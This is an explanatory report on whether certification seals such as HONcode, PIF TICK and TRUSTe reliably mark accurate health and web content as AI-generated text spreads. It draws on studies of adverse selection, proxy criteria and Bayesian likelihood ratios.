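# Can certification seals mark reliable content on a web full of AI-generated text and images?

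## What a seal claims and what must hold for it to work

A certification mark is a sign that one organisation owns and others display. The owner writes a standard, checks whether a product or service meets it, and licenses those who pass to show the sign. Shoppers know such marks from food packaging and electrical goods. Health websites have carried them since 1996, when the Health On the Net Foundation began to grant its HONcode seal, and shops, publishers and social networks have since adopted marks of their own. Now that language models can write a competent-looking medical article in seconds, readers have more reason to want a third party's assurance that somebody checked it.

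Under United States law, the certifier owns a certification mark and must control how others use it, but may not make or sell the goods it certifies, according to the country's *Certification and Collective Marks Formalities* (2009), a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization. The certifier must also file its written standards and state what the mark certifies. Examiners reject broad words such as "quality" in that statement, and would probably reject "reliable content" too. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC similarly described a legally protected mark that an outside assessor uses to indicate that a product, process, person, system or body meets specified requirements (ISO/IEC, 2003).

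The word "seal" is used more loosely on the web. *Digital Seals*, from the German broadcaster DW, applies it to signed records of where a photograph came from, although no outsider has checked what the photograph shows. In this report, a mark is any sign on content, a site or an account that is meant to tell readers or machines something about it. A seal is a mark from a third party, the certifier, who says it has checked the holder against stated criteria. Reliable content is content whose claims are accurate and complete enough to act on safely.

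### Five claims, one wrong dose

Marks on the web stand for five different claims, none of which is that the content is reliable. A hypothetical page on fever in infants illustrates the difference. It has a table of paracetamol doses by body weight, in which a misplaced decimal point makes one dose ten times too high.

The site may follow a certifier's rules. Rules for health sites typically require proxy criteria, which are easily checked features that stand in for checking the claims themselves, such as a named author, references, and a statement of who funds the site. The fever page has all of these, but nobody recalculated the table.

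The account that shares the page may belong to the children's clinic it names, and an identity badge would then correctly confirm this. The image at the top is a real photograph of a real dosing syringe, and it may also have the history that its file records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main specification for signed records of a file's history, and it tells users that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true or accurate. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes provenance, which is a file's history, from authenticity, which concerns whether the content truthfully represents events.

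A seal may claim that a human wrote the text. The best-known mark of this kind is run by the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, and described in its *Human Authored FAQ*. It covers only books, though the Guild plans to extend it to articles. Authors verify their identity and sign a declaration that the text contains no more than a trivial amount of AI output. The Guild does not test the text, because it knows of no truly reliable test. Even a perfect test would not show that the text is accurate, since people also make errors such as misplacing a decimal point.

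Finally, a credential badge may show that the author is a licensed paediatrician. Of the five claims, this one is the most relevant to the table's accuracy, because a paediatrician ought to notice an absurd dose, although this author missed the one in the table.

Conversely, an anonymous page written by a chatbot, on a site with no seal and no signed images, can contain a correct table. Each of the five claims is therefore at best indirect evidence that the advice is accurate, and its strength as evidence depends on how often the claim and accurate advice occur together.

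### The conditions

A seal is useful only if sites that meet its criteria are more reliable than sites that don't. For example, a certifier might check medical sites for named authors and references. However careful that check is, it can reveal something about accuracy without a review of the medical content only if sites with these features make fewer errors than sites without them.

The certifier must also keep bad applicants out. Site owners choose whether to apply, and an untrustworthy owner may gain more from a cheap seal than one whom customers already trust. The result is adverse selection, in which less trustworthy owners apply more often. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that sites with the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known web certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

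Holders who stop meeting the standard must lose the seal. This requires repeated checks, and the revised international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2021), clarifies the surveillance requirement. The withdrawal must also take effect wherever the seal appears. Nikon revoked a camera's signing certificate in November 2025 after a user showed how to make the camera sign an AI image. Golaszewski and colleagues show that one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid months later.

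A seal works only if outsiders cannot copy it, yet anyone can save a logo from one page and paste it into another. Trademark law lets a certifier sue imitators, but a lawsuit comes after readers have seen the fake. The Authors Guild gives each title a registration number and keeps a public database, which protects only readers who look the number up.

A seal also works only if someone acts on it. DW asks whether its own audience would click on a provenance record and check it. Increasingly, readers never visit the page. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms. The figures come from a survey of 3,488 members of a standing panel, weighted to represent all US adults, in the last full week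 of June 2026. In a poll that the health research organisation KFF (2026) published the same month, 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. A badge on a web page doesn't help chatbot users unless the chatbot, or the search engine behind it, takes the badge into account when it picks sources.

The following sections examine whether each condition holds. Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. A rigorous seal does not help readers if nobody notices it, and a well-known seal may leave them worse off if any site can copy it onto its pages.

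### Bayes' rule for a seal

How much should a seal change a reader's mind? Edelman answers with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Before looking for a seal, the reader thinks a page is reliable with probability P(reliable). After seeing one, the probability becomes

P(reliable given seal) = P(seal given reliable) × P(reliable) ÷ P(seal).

Sealed pages are either reliable or unreliable, so the denominator splits into two parts:

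P(seal) = P(seal given reliable) × P(reliable) + P(seal given unreliable) × P(unreliable).

The seal is good news only if P(reliable given seal) is greater than P(reliable). Dividing both sides of that inequality by P(reliable) and multiplying by P(seal) gives

P(seal given reliable) > P(seal given reliable) × P(reliable) + P(seal given unreliable) × P(unreliable).

Now move the first term on the right over to the left. Since 1 − P(reliable) is the same as P(unreliable), the left side becomes P(seal given reliable) × P(unreliable). The factor P(unreliable) then stands on both sides and cancels, provided that some pages are unreliable, and what remains is

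P(seal given reliable) > P(seal given unreliable).

For a seal to work, reliable pages must carry it more often than unreliable ones do. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a reliable page carries the seal divided by the probability that an unreliable page does, must therefore exceed 1. This condition does not depend on how strict the certifier's rules look on paper. Researchers can test it by counting whether sealed sites are trustworthy more often than unsealed ones, which is an equivalent condition.

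The likelihood ratio determines whether a seal raises or lowers a reader's confidence in a page, but the resulting confidence also depends on how confident the reader was before seeing the seal. Suppose a certifier seals half of all reliable pages and a tenth of all unreliable ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. These numbers are invented. The table shows the results for this certifier on two webs of 1,000 pages each.

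| | Half of all pages reliable | One page in ten reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable pages | 500 | 100 |
| Reliable pages with the seal | 250 | 50 |
| Unreliable pages with the seal | 50 | 90 |
| Chance that a sealed page is reliable | 250 of 300, or 83% | 50 of 140, or 36% |
| Chance that an unsealed page is reliable | 250 of 700, or 36% | 50 of 860, or 6% |

An increase in unreliable text can weaken a seal even if the certifier's checks stay the same. The certifier is equally accurate in both columns, but a sealed page in the poorer web is only as likely to be reliable as an unsealed page in the better one. To bring the figure for sealed pages back to 83%, the certifier would need a likelihood ratio of 45, which means letting through about 1% of unreliable pages instead of 10%.

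### What cheap AI text changes

Researchers have only partly answered whether the web is sliding from the left column towards the right. AI-written text has become common. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimate that roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They drew 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive, took the oldest archived copy of each page and ran its longest paragraph through the detector Pangram v3. They kept only English text and dropped pages whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a similar share, over a third, among pages in a July 2026 web crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. However,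 only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these are not a random subset.

Estimates for all pages, old and new, disagree more. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 32.8% of English-only pages. Bestvater and colleagues found 10% for English pages a month earlier. Visokay and colleagues corrected for texts that detectors miss or wrongly flag and left out very short pages, whereas Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that a single detector flagged. It is unclear how much each choice contributes to the gap.

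But AI-written text is not necessarily unreliable. In their web samples, Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the share of AI text in a month and the rate of false statements (a correlation of −0.19, p = 0.27), although three quarters of the US adults they surveyed leaned towards the view that they meet more false information as AI text spreads. The web data end in May 2025 and average over every subject, so they don't show what has happened to health pages in particular. The fall from one half to one in ten in the table above remains an assumption.

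How much AI text a reader encounters also depends on where they look. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked tier of the web, 11.6% in the most central tier, and only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. The reader who needs a seal is therefore the one who follows links to an unknown clinic's blog, rather than the one who starts at a government health site.

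The evidence is firmer for damage to the surface signs that readers used before there were certifiers. Careful prose once took time and some command of the subject, so it was some evidence of the writer's effort and knowledge. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined this sign in 2.1 million preprints, research papers posted before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. Among papers without detectable AI help, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue, but among AI-assisted papers it went with a lower chance. The same reversal appeared in the reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Publication is a rough measure of quality, and the study checked only abstracts for AI use, but the pattern held in all three preprint archives. *Making Talk Cheap*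 (2025) describes a similar reversal in job applications on an online labour platform. Before language models, applicants who put in more effort sent stronger-looking applications, but among users of the platform's AI writing tool, more effort went with weaker-looking ones.

References and credentials have also become easy to fake. A model can produce a plausible bibliography, and a generated portrait and a paragraph of biography are enough to invent an expert. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, note that weak manuscripts now arrive with citations that pass automated checks. They also cite an experiment in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions. The referees' flags were therefore weak evidence of a flaw, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

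This matters for seals because proxy criteria are largely surface signs that a certifier inspects on the reader's behalf. If AI lets more unreliable sites meet them, the likelihood ratio falls along with the base rate. If the certifier in the invented example began sealing a quarter of unreliable pages instead of a tenth, its ratio would drop from 5 to 2, and a sealed page in the poorer web would be reliable 18% of the time.

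Bichler and Gopal model a version of this problem for academic journals and extend the model to app stores and marketplace badges. Authors divide their effort between substance and presentation, reviewers reward some mixture of the two, and a certificate is as credible as the share of genuine work among everything it endorses. Reviewers can reward polish up to a threshold, and the certificate will still encourage more substantive work than automated validity checks alone. When polish becomes easier to produce, the threshold falls, other things equal, so a harmless review process can become harmful even if the reviewers change nothing. Credibility can also collapse abruptly. As worthless work wins endorsement, honest authors benefit less from the certificate, some of them stop applying, and the genuine share falls further. The model is theoretical and nobody has tested it on web seals, but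 it suggests that a certifier who checks for polish, references and a named author is at greater risk from language models than one who checks facts such as a drug dose.

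## What health seals check and whether it tracks accuracy

HONcode's reviewers checked how a health website presented its information but did not check its medical claims. In *Accessing Reliable Health Information on the Web*, Boyer, Gaudinat and colleagues state that certification "does not evaluate the veracity of the site's content per se". Several of them founded or ran the Health On the Net Foundation (HON), so this is the certifier's own account. Yet they also write that readers who face contradictory information can trust certified sites.

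HON adapted the code from the conventions of printed medical journals. The table lists the code's eight principles with results from two small tests reported in *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection* (Boyer and Dolamic, 2015). In one, a senior reviewer looked for evidence of each principle on 27 health sites, nine of which already held the seal. In the other, three senior reviewers each judged the same 36 sites.

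| Principle | What the site had to do | Sites with evidence of it, out of 27 | Agreement between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Give the authors' qualifications | 21 | 93% |
| Complementarity | Explain that its information supports the doctor-patient relationship and does not replace it | 26 | 80% |
| Privacy | Keep visitors' personal data confidential | 24 | 85% |
| Attribution | Cite sources and date medical pages | 16 (sources), 21 (dates) | 89% (sources), 80% (dates) |
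| Justifiability | Back up claims about benefits and performance | 6 | 74% |
| Transparency | Be accessible and give contact details | 26 | 95% |
| Financial disclosure | Identify who funds it | 17 | 87% |
| Advertising policy | Keep advertising distinct from editorial content | 16 | 85% |

A review began when a site's owner asked for one. For each principle, the reviewer searched the site for a passage that satisfied it, then copied the passage and its address into HON's file. Where the site fell short, the reviewer sent its editor recommendations. The work took 80 minutes on average. Certified sites agreed to display the seal and accept continued scrutiny, and from 2014 they paid for the yearly reassessment, from 50 euros for non-profit sites to 325 euros for high-ranked commercial ones. The early scheme may have been looser, since Risk and Dzenowagis (2001), in *Review Of Internet Health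 Information Quality Initiatives*, classed HONcode as a code of conduct with no enforcement, not as third-party certification.

Once reviewers had found a passage that satisfied a principle, they did not check the site's other pages for it. One byline listing a medical degree could therefore satisfy the authority principle for a site with hundreds of articles. In the fever example above, the faulty dose table could be on a page that no reviewer had opened.

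Of the principles, justifiability had the most bearing on the accuracy of medical content because it required support for claims that a treatment works. The reviewer found evidence of it on only six of the 27 sites, fewer than for any other principle, so at least three of the nine certified sites showed none. Boyer and Dolamic explain that a site can conform without meeting a principle that does not apply to it. Reviewers also agreed less about justifiability than about any other principle.

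### PIF TICK certifies the producer

HONcode ended in 2022. In the UK, the Patient Information Forum (PIF), a membership body for producers of health information, has run the PIF TICK scheme since 2020. Germany's InfoCure has a similar aim. PIF looks at how an organisation produces its information and certifies the organisation, not individual pages.

The Patient Information Forum's *PIF TICK Criteria at a glance* (2024) lists ten criteria: production systems, staff training, a need for the material, evidence, user involvement, health inequalities, transparency and legal compliance, feedback, dissemination, and impact. Several go well beyond HONcode. The organisation must put a named person in charge of quality, control versions, record conflicts of interest and what it did about them, and have a sign-off process for finished material. It must test material with the people who will use it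 and act on reports of inaccuracies. The evidence criterion requires it to use current, trustworthy sources, involve appropriate experts, and present risks and benefits in an accurate and balanced way.

Applicants first map their own process onto the criteria. According to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF TICK annual assessment process* (2024), PIF then assesses them and writes an action plan, and applicants may use the logo once they have carried out the plan. PIF repeats the assessment every year. Richards Golini's *Establishing trust in healthcare information* describes the experience of Karger, a certified medical publisher. The full framework has almost 40 criteria and sub-criteria and is not a pass-fail scheme. After its third assessment, Karger kept its certificate, received a list of improvements to make within a year, and was told to expect spot checks from then on.

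The Patient Information Forum's *PIF TICK certification for organisations* lists annual fees that depend on turnover, from £600 to £3,780 for non-profit bodies and from £660 to £4,200 for companies. Companies that turn over more than £100 million get a price on request. The highest listed fee is more than ten times HONcode's, though it also covers more, including guidance and membership.

A clinic with this certificate has a colleague who signs off the fever page and a way for parents to report mistakes. Either might catch the misplaced decimal point. The Patient Information Forum's evidence on how often such safeguards work consists mainly of its members' opinions. Its *Setting standards for patient information* summarises a 2025 survey in which eight in ten certified organisations said the scheme had "transformed" or "improved" their health information. These organisations were rating their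 own work, and the survey had no comparison group of uncertified producers.

### Do the proxy criteria predict accuracy?

In the early years of health seals, hardly anyone tested whether sites that met a certifier's criteria had fewer errors than other sites. Gagliardi and Jadad looked for such evidence twice among the awards and seals displayed on health websites, first in a 1998 review and again in *Examination of instruments used to rate quality of health information* (2002). The 1998 review covered 47 rating schemes. They found a description of how the criteria were developed for 14 schemes and instructions for use for five, but no scheme had a report on whether two raters would agree or whether the ratings measured quality.

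By 2001 Gagliardi and Jadad had found 51 more instruments for rating health websites. Eleven remained only as logos on other people's websites, 35 did not disclose their criteria, and the other five showed no sign of having been validated. Boyer and Dolamic later filled part of this gap for HONcode by reporting figures on agreement between reviewers. But even perfect agreement that a page names its author doesn't show whether the author is right.

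*Efficacy of Quality Criteria to Identify Potentially Harmful Information* (Walji, Sagaram and colleagues, 2004) is the most thorough test of the criteria themselves. In July 2003 the team searched for "ginseng and cancer", "ginkgo and memory loss", and "St. John's wort and depression" on the ten most popular search engines. They kept every relevant site on the first page of results, including paid links, which left 150 sites after they removed duplicates. One researcher checked each site against 15 proxy criteria, such as a named author, references, a date and a statement of ownership. The team had picked these 15 from a list of 22 because two raters could agree on them.

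Two clinically trained reviewers judged the content separately. They used two reference works on herbal medicine to list critical facts for each herb, including safe doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. They then read each site with its name, logo and links removed, looking for missing warnings and for statements that could cause physical harm if a reader acted on them.

Thirty-eight sites (25%) contained harmful statements. Nineteen recommended doses that could be toxic, twelve suggested dangerous combinations with conventional drugs, ten steered readers away from conventional treatment, and five could have delayed a diagnosis. Vital information was missing from 145 sites (97%), most often the conditions under which people should not take the herb.

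Walji and colleagues tested whether any of this was related to the proxy criteria. They ran 44 statistical tests, on single criteria, groups of criteria and overall scores, and none was significant at the 0.01 level, which they had chosen because they were running so many tests. Their counts can also be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for each criterion, if a site with no harmful statements is counted as reliable. This standard is lenient, since most of those sites still omitted warnings.

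| Criterion | Met by the 38 sites with harmful statements | Met by the 112 other sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named author | 11 (29%) | 30 (27%) | 0.9 |
| Author's credentials | 3 (8%) | 14 (13%) | 1.6 |
| References | 14 (37%) | 40 (36%) | 1.0 |
| Date of creation or update | 13 (34%) | 36 (32%) | 0.9 |
| Ownership disclosed | 35 (92%) | 109 (97%) | 1.1 |
| Sources clear | 31 (82%) | 69 (62%) | 0.8 |
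| Editorial review process | 5 (13%) | 4 (4%) | 0.3 |

A named author, references and a date were about equally common in both groups, so a seal that rewarded them would not have helped readers identify sites with harmful statements. The figure for credentials looks better but rests on 17 sites and could easily be chance. Oddly, the last two rows show that sites with clear sources or an editorial review process were more likely to contain harmful statements, and both differences would have passed the looser 0.05 threshold. Walji and colleagues suspect chance here too, which is reasonable because 44 tests at that threshold should produce about two false positives.

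The result for omissions is weaker than it sounds because only five sites had none. About half of the 44 tests therefore compared a group of 145 with a group of five and had little chance of detecting a difference. Those five sites do show how poorly the usual cues worked. None contained a harmful statement either, but four were commercial, including two that sold products, and only one belonged to a cancer charity.

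### Evidence in favour of the criteria

HON took a more favourable view of its code. According to Boyer, Gaudinat and colleagues, studies have shown that websites following the code contain more reliable health information than randomly chosen ones. They cite only one study, on websites about chest pain, which is weak evidence for a claim about health information in general.

The studies that Walji and colleagues cite against their own result give better support for a link between such criteria and accuracy. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that breast-cancer sites were more accurate if they met more of four benchmarks (authorship, references, dates and disclosure). Other groups had linked accuracy to a copyright notice on sites about fever in children, to a stated editorial policy on sites about depression, and to references and the absence of a financial interest on sites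 about St John's wort. The St John's wort finding conflicts most directly with the herbal study, because a third of the 150 sites in that study came from a search for the same herb.

These studies did not all measure the same thing. Walji and colleagues measured harm because much herbal medicine lacks an agreed standard of accuracy, but a page can be inaccurate without being harmful. The results may also depend on the subject. Breast cancer sites that name authors and cite papers may largely belong to hospitals and charities with oncologists on their staff, while a supplement enthusiast writing about ginseng can name an author and cite sources just as readily. If so, the proxy criteria work only where they happen to pick out expert institutions, and a certifier would have to test them subject by subject. Burkell (2004) reviewed five such evaluations in *Health information seals of approval*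 and concluded that the criteria had at best a tentative relationship to the quality of information.

So far this section has covered only the criteria, to which the seal adds a reviewer and a yearly check. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, Ling, de Pieri and colleagues (2024) compared sites with and without the HONcode seal. They scored the first 20 sites that Google returned for "statin" and "statin side effects" on their coverage of 20 points from medical guidelines and related sources. Each point was worth two marks if covered fully and one if covered partly, for a maximum of 40. The eight sites with the seal averaged 16 and the twelve without it averaged 13.25, a difference that was not statistically significant (P=.18).

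That result comes from too few sites to show that the seal was worthless. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the individual scores, runs from about 1.4 points in favour of the unsealed sites to 6.9 points in favour of the sealed ones, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a large one. If the true difference were 2.75 points, a study would need about 40 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

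The statin study also could not show whether seals separate true pages from false ones, because no site contradicted any of the 20 points. Its accuracy score in effect measured completeness. All 20 sites came from the top of Google's results, where readers need a seal least. Scores varied widely within each group. Sealed sites scored between 9 and 21, and the highest score, 23, went to Wikipedia, which had no seal.

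In a second comparison, Ling and colleagues scored each site's credibility out of 13, based on features such as references, author qualifications and disclosed funding, many of which HONcode required. Sealed sites averaged 8.5 and unsealed sites 6.75, but the difference was again not statistically significant. The seal itself earned one of the 13 points, which may account for more than half of the gap. Certified sites therefore had no clear lead even on the features that HON's reviewers were supposed to check. Sites with higher credibility scores also did not have significantly higher accuracy scores.

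### Readers assume that someone checked the facts

Burkell asked 61 first-year undergraduates what they thought a health seal certified. They saw examples of invented seals and rated 28 criteria from 1 to 10 by how likely each was to count towards such a seal. Criteria about accuracy, currency, completeness and lack of bias averaged 8.9. Proxy criteria averaged 7.5, and features of the site, such as a search function, averaged 6.2. "Accurate, reliable, and error-free" information scored highest, at 9.5.

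The students also rated how well they could judge each criterion themselves, and the order was reversed. They felt least able to judge accuracy and the other core qualities (5.1), more able to judge proxy criteria (6.6), and most able to judge features of the site (7.5). They therefore expected a seal to check the qualities they felt least able to judge. A certifier that looks for a byline and a date is checking things readers can check without help.

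Of the three health seals Burkell examined, only MedCERTAIN, a European project, planned any expert review of content, and only at the highest of its three levels. The American accreditor URAC wrote that its programme "is not designed to guarantee a minimum level of quality for health content". A convenience sample of media students cannot represent everyone who looks up symptoms. People who know a real seal might also understand it better, although Burkell cites earlier research in which consumers read too much even into the Good Housekeeping seal, which had been in use since 1910.

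Burkell argues that most health information has no gold standard to check it against, so she does not recommend that certifiers start checking facts. Gagliardi and Jadad make the same objection. It holds for many questions, such as whether a patient without symptoms should take a statin, but less so for a paracetamol dose, which any formulary gives.

The studies of accuracy also show that content review is feasible for a single topic. Walji and colleagues needed two reference works and two clinicians. To test whether the judgments could be repeated, they had two more clinicians review 30 of the sites. These two agreed about harmful statements on 87% of the sites, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most sites had no such statements. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.26. After each pair discussed its disagreements, the two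 pairs agreed on 93% of sites, with a kappa of 0.71. Boyer and Dolamic's kappas for HONcode's principles ranged from −0.11 to 0.76. Pairs of clinicians can therefore judge harmful statements about as consistently as HON's experts judged most proxy criteria, but single clinicians may be less consistent.

The greater obstacle is the work needed to check facts. A HON reviewer could apply the same eight principles to an asthma site and an acne site, but a certifier who checked facts would need a separate checklist for each topic, two clinicians to apply it, and a new version whenever the guidelines changed.

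### When a language model can meet the criteria

Dishonest site owners could always add a false byline. Walji and colleagues pointed out that anyone can put a copyright notice on a page without changing the health information, even though one study had found the notice to be a sign of accuracy. Many owners didn't bother, which limited the damage. The average herbal site met 6.3 of the 15 criteria, and only 27% named an author. Where the criteria did predict accuracy, the reason may be that careful organisations were more likely to fill in these details.

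A language model removes that difference. On request, it can supply references, invented experts, a funding statement, a disclaimer about seeing a doctor, a privacy policy and an advertising policy, which together cover most of HONcode's list.

HON's attempt to automate its reviews shows how much the code depended on wording. Boyer and Dolamic trained a simple text classifier on passages that reviewers had saved over the years, so that it could recognise each principle by its typical vocabulary. It did well on some principles, such as contact details, where the human expert agreed with every site it flagged. For justifiability, the better of two settings flagged twelve sites, and the expert agreed on five. Generated text would easily satisfy this kind of software, because language models produce typical vocabulary.

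Two of the eight principles could still be informative if the certifier did more checking. Under authority, a reviewer could look up the named doctor in a medical register. Under justifiability, a reviewer could open the references and check that they exist and support the claim. Both checks compare the page with an outside source that the site's owner does not control. Checking the references is already a partial review of the content, with the work that involves.

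PIF TICK is harder to satisfy with text alone. A model can draft a procedure manual or the minutes of a user-testing session, but the applicant must also carry out an action plan and face an assessor every year. Inventing a whole production process takes more work than inventing a byline, and the fee discourages anyone from certifying hundreds of throwaway sites.

The Patient Information Forum (PIF) has changed its criteria only slightly to address AI. Its *PIF TICK Criteria at a glance* (2022) does not mention AI. The October 2024 version adds one line, under production systems, requiring organisations to document clearly any use of AI in their production process. The Pharma Letter's *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* describes the change as "requirements on the safe use of AI", which overstates a duty to keep records. The 2024 summary does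 not require producers to tell readers about AI use or to have a human check every generated passage, although the general rules on sign-off and expert involvement still apply.

The same revision dropped a set of checks on spelling, typeface, headings and working links. The Patient Information Forum (PIF) said in *PIF publishes framework for the development of AI use policies* that it aimed to avoid duplication and streamline the assessment. The scheme lost little by dropping them, since a language model easily gets most of these details right.

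Using AI does not disqualify an organisation from certification by the Patient Information Forum (PIF). PIF published a framework to help members write an AI policy, which counts towards the first criterion. Its training workshop, *Integrating AI into health information production workflows*, covers where human judgment must remain and where AI could help with tasks such as gathering evidence, checking reading level and adapting one resource into four formats. A certified organisation may therefore publish a fever page that a model drafted, provided that it has recorded the fact. Whether a tenfold dosing error gets through then depends on whether the expert who signs off the page recalculates the table or only reads the prose.

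## Who applies for seals, who pays and who is removed

Even a certifier with good criteria can end up with bad members, because less trustworthy owners tend to apply more often. This pattern, called adverse selection, also occurs in insurance, where people who buy annuities, which pay an income until death, live longer than people who don't.

The effect of applications can be separated from the effect of the certifier's checks by splitting the likelihood ratio into two parts:

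likelihood ratio = application ratio × pass ratio.

The application ratio is the share of reliable sites that apply divided by the share of unreliable sites that apply. The pass ratio is the share of reliable applicants who get the seal divided by the share of unreliable applicants who get it. The likelihood ratio is the product of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certifier passes 90% of reliable applicants and 30% of unreliable ones, for a pass ratio of 3. If unreliable sites apply four times as often as reliable ones, the application ratio is 1/4 and the likelihood ratio is 0.75. The seal should then make readers less confident that a site is reliable, even though the certifier's checks are fairly good.

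Fees can also lower the pass ratio. Applicants usually pay the certifier. In the 2006 blog post *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman pointed out that many certifiers earn money for each seal they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant.

### Half a million sites

Edelman measured adverse selection on about half a million of the web's most visited sites, using traffic data from a large US internet provider. The verdicts on these sites came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software entered a different email address into each web form and counted the messages that arrived. It downloaded every program that a site offered, installed it on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

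Edelman compared these verdicts with TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list and with BBBOnLine's list. BBBOnLine ran a privacy seal for the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a US self-regulation body with local chapters.

| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal | BBBOnLine privacy seal | No BBBOnLine privacy seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 | 284 | 515,898 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 | 3 | 13,196 |
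| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites carried the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but seeing it should have made a reader slightly more suspicious of the site. Untrustworthy sites must have applied at least 2.2 times as often as trustworthy ones, unless TRUSTe approved a larger share of their applications.

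For BBBOnLine, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.4, so its seal was evidence in a site's favor, but this result depends on only three bad sites. If BBBOnLine's members had been no better than other sites, about seven of the 287 would have been bad, and chance alone would produce three or fewer bad sites about 7% of the time.

Edelman's main test is whether sealed sites are trustworthy more often than unsealed ones. This is equivalent to a likelihood ratio above 1, but the proof in the paper's appendix has an inequality sign the wrong way round in its conclusion. A correct proof is short. Let *a* be the number of trustworthy sites with the seal, *b* trustworthy sites without it, *c* untrustworthy sites with it, and *d* untrustworthy sites without it. The likelihood ratio exceeds 1 if

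a ÷ (a + b) > c ÷ (c + d).

Multiplying both sides by (a + b)(c + d) gives ac + ad > ac + bc, and subtracting ac leaves ad > bc. Sealed sites are trustworthy more often than unsealed ones if

a ÷ (a + c) > b ÷ (b + d).

Multiplying both sides by (a + c)(b + d) gives ab + ad > ab + bc, which also simplifies to ad > bc. Each step can be reversed, so each condition holds exactly when the other does. For TRUSTe, ad is about 11.5 million and bc is about 25.8 million, so the seal fails both tests. For BBBOnLine, ad is about 3.7 million and bc is about 1.5 million, so the seal passes both.

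Sites with a seal might differ from other sites in ways that affect SiteAdvisor's verdict. Edelman therefore controlled for traffic and for whether the address ended in .com or .org, and TRUSTe members were still significantly less likely to be trustworthy. More complex sites, with downloads or sign-up forms, also have more ways to fail than static pages. Among the complex sites alone, the association for TRUSTe was weaker but still significant. The results for BBBOnLine were not significant in any of these regressions. Edelman writes that BBBOnLine's advantage also holds among the complex sites, but his table gives a negative coefficient for them. Either the sign is another misprint or the advantage disappears, so the evidence for the BBBOnLine seal is much weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe's.

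### How a bad seal survives

If readers knew that a seal was worthless, they would ignore it, and site owners would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some readers learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that carried it in the past. TRUSTe's founding members were trustworthy companies that hoped to avoid privacy regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Sites with more controversial practices joined later and could benefit from the early members' reputation.

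On this account, the quality of members should fall over time. Edelman took old membership lists from the Internet Archive and found that the share of untrustworthy members rose from 0% in January 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006. (The 2006 figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers all 1,554 listed members, including those outside the traffic sample.) TRUSTe had only 28 members in January 1998, so the rise from 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 is better evidence. But Edelman applied SiteAdvisor's later verdicts to every year, which assumes that sites never changed. Untrustworthy sites that closed early may also be missing from the data, which would make the early lists look cleaner than they were.

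TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Neither figure rules out adverse selection, because a certifier can reject many bad applicants and still certify too many. TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This is a fair point about what the seal promised, since TRUSTe's website programme did not restrict how many emails a site sent or whether its downloads contained spyware. A site could therefore fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that users treat a seal as a general sign of good business practice, much as Burkell's students expected a health seal to cover accuracy. Edelman also cites a privacy study of 200 sites by LaRose and Rifon, in which certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection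 than those of uncertified sites.

TRUSTe also said that, of four members Edelman had named, two had left the programme, one was still certified and would have its software reviewed, and the fourth, FunWebProducts, was on the list only because of a database error. Edelman responded that one of the two former members had held its seal for at least 13 months, and that at least six near-identical sister sites of FunWebProducts were also on the list. Even if all seven sites were among the 50 untrustworthy members, removing them would leave 43 untrustworthy members out of 917, or 4.7%, still almost twice the rate for uncertified sites.

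### Why the stricter programme stayed small

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local BBB chapter, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Local staff could also judge a nearby business better than a distant office.

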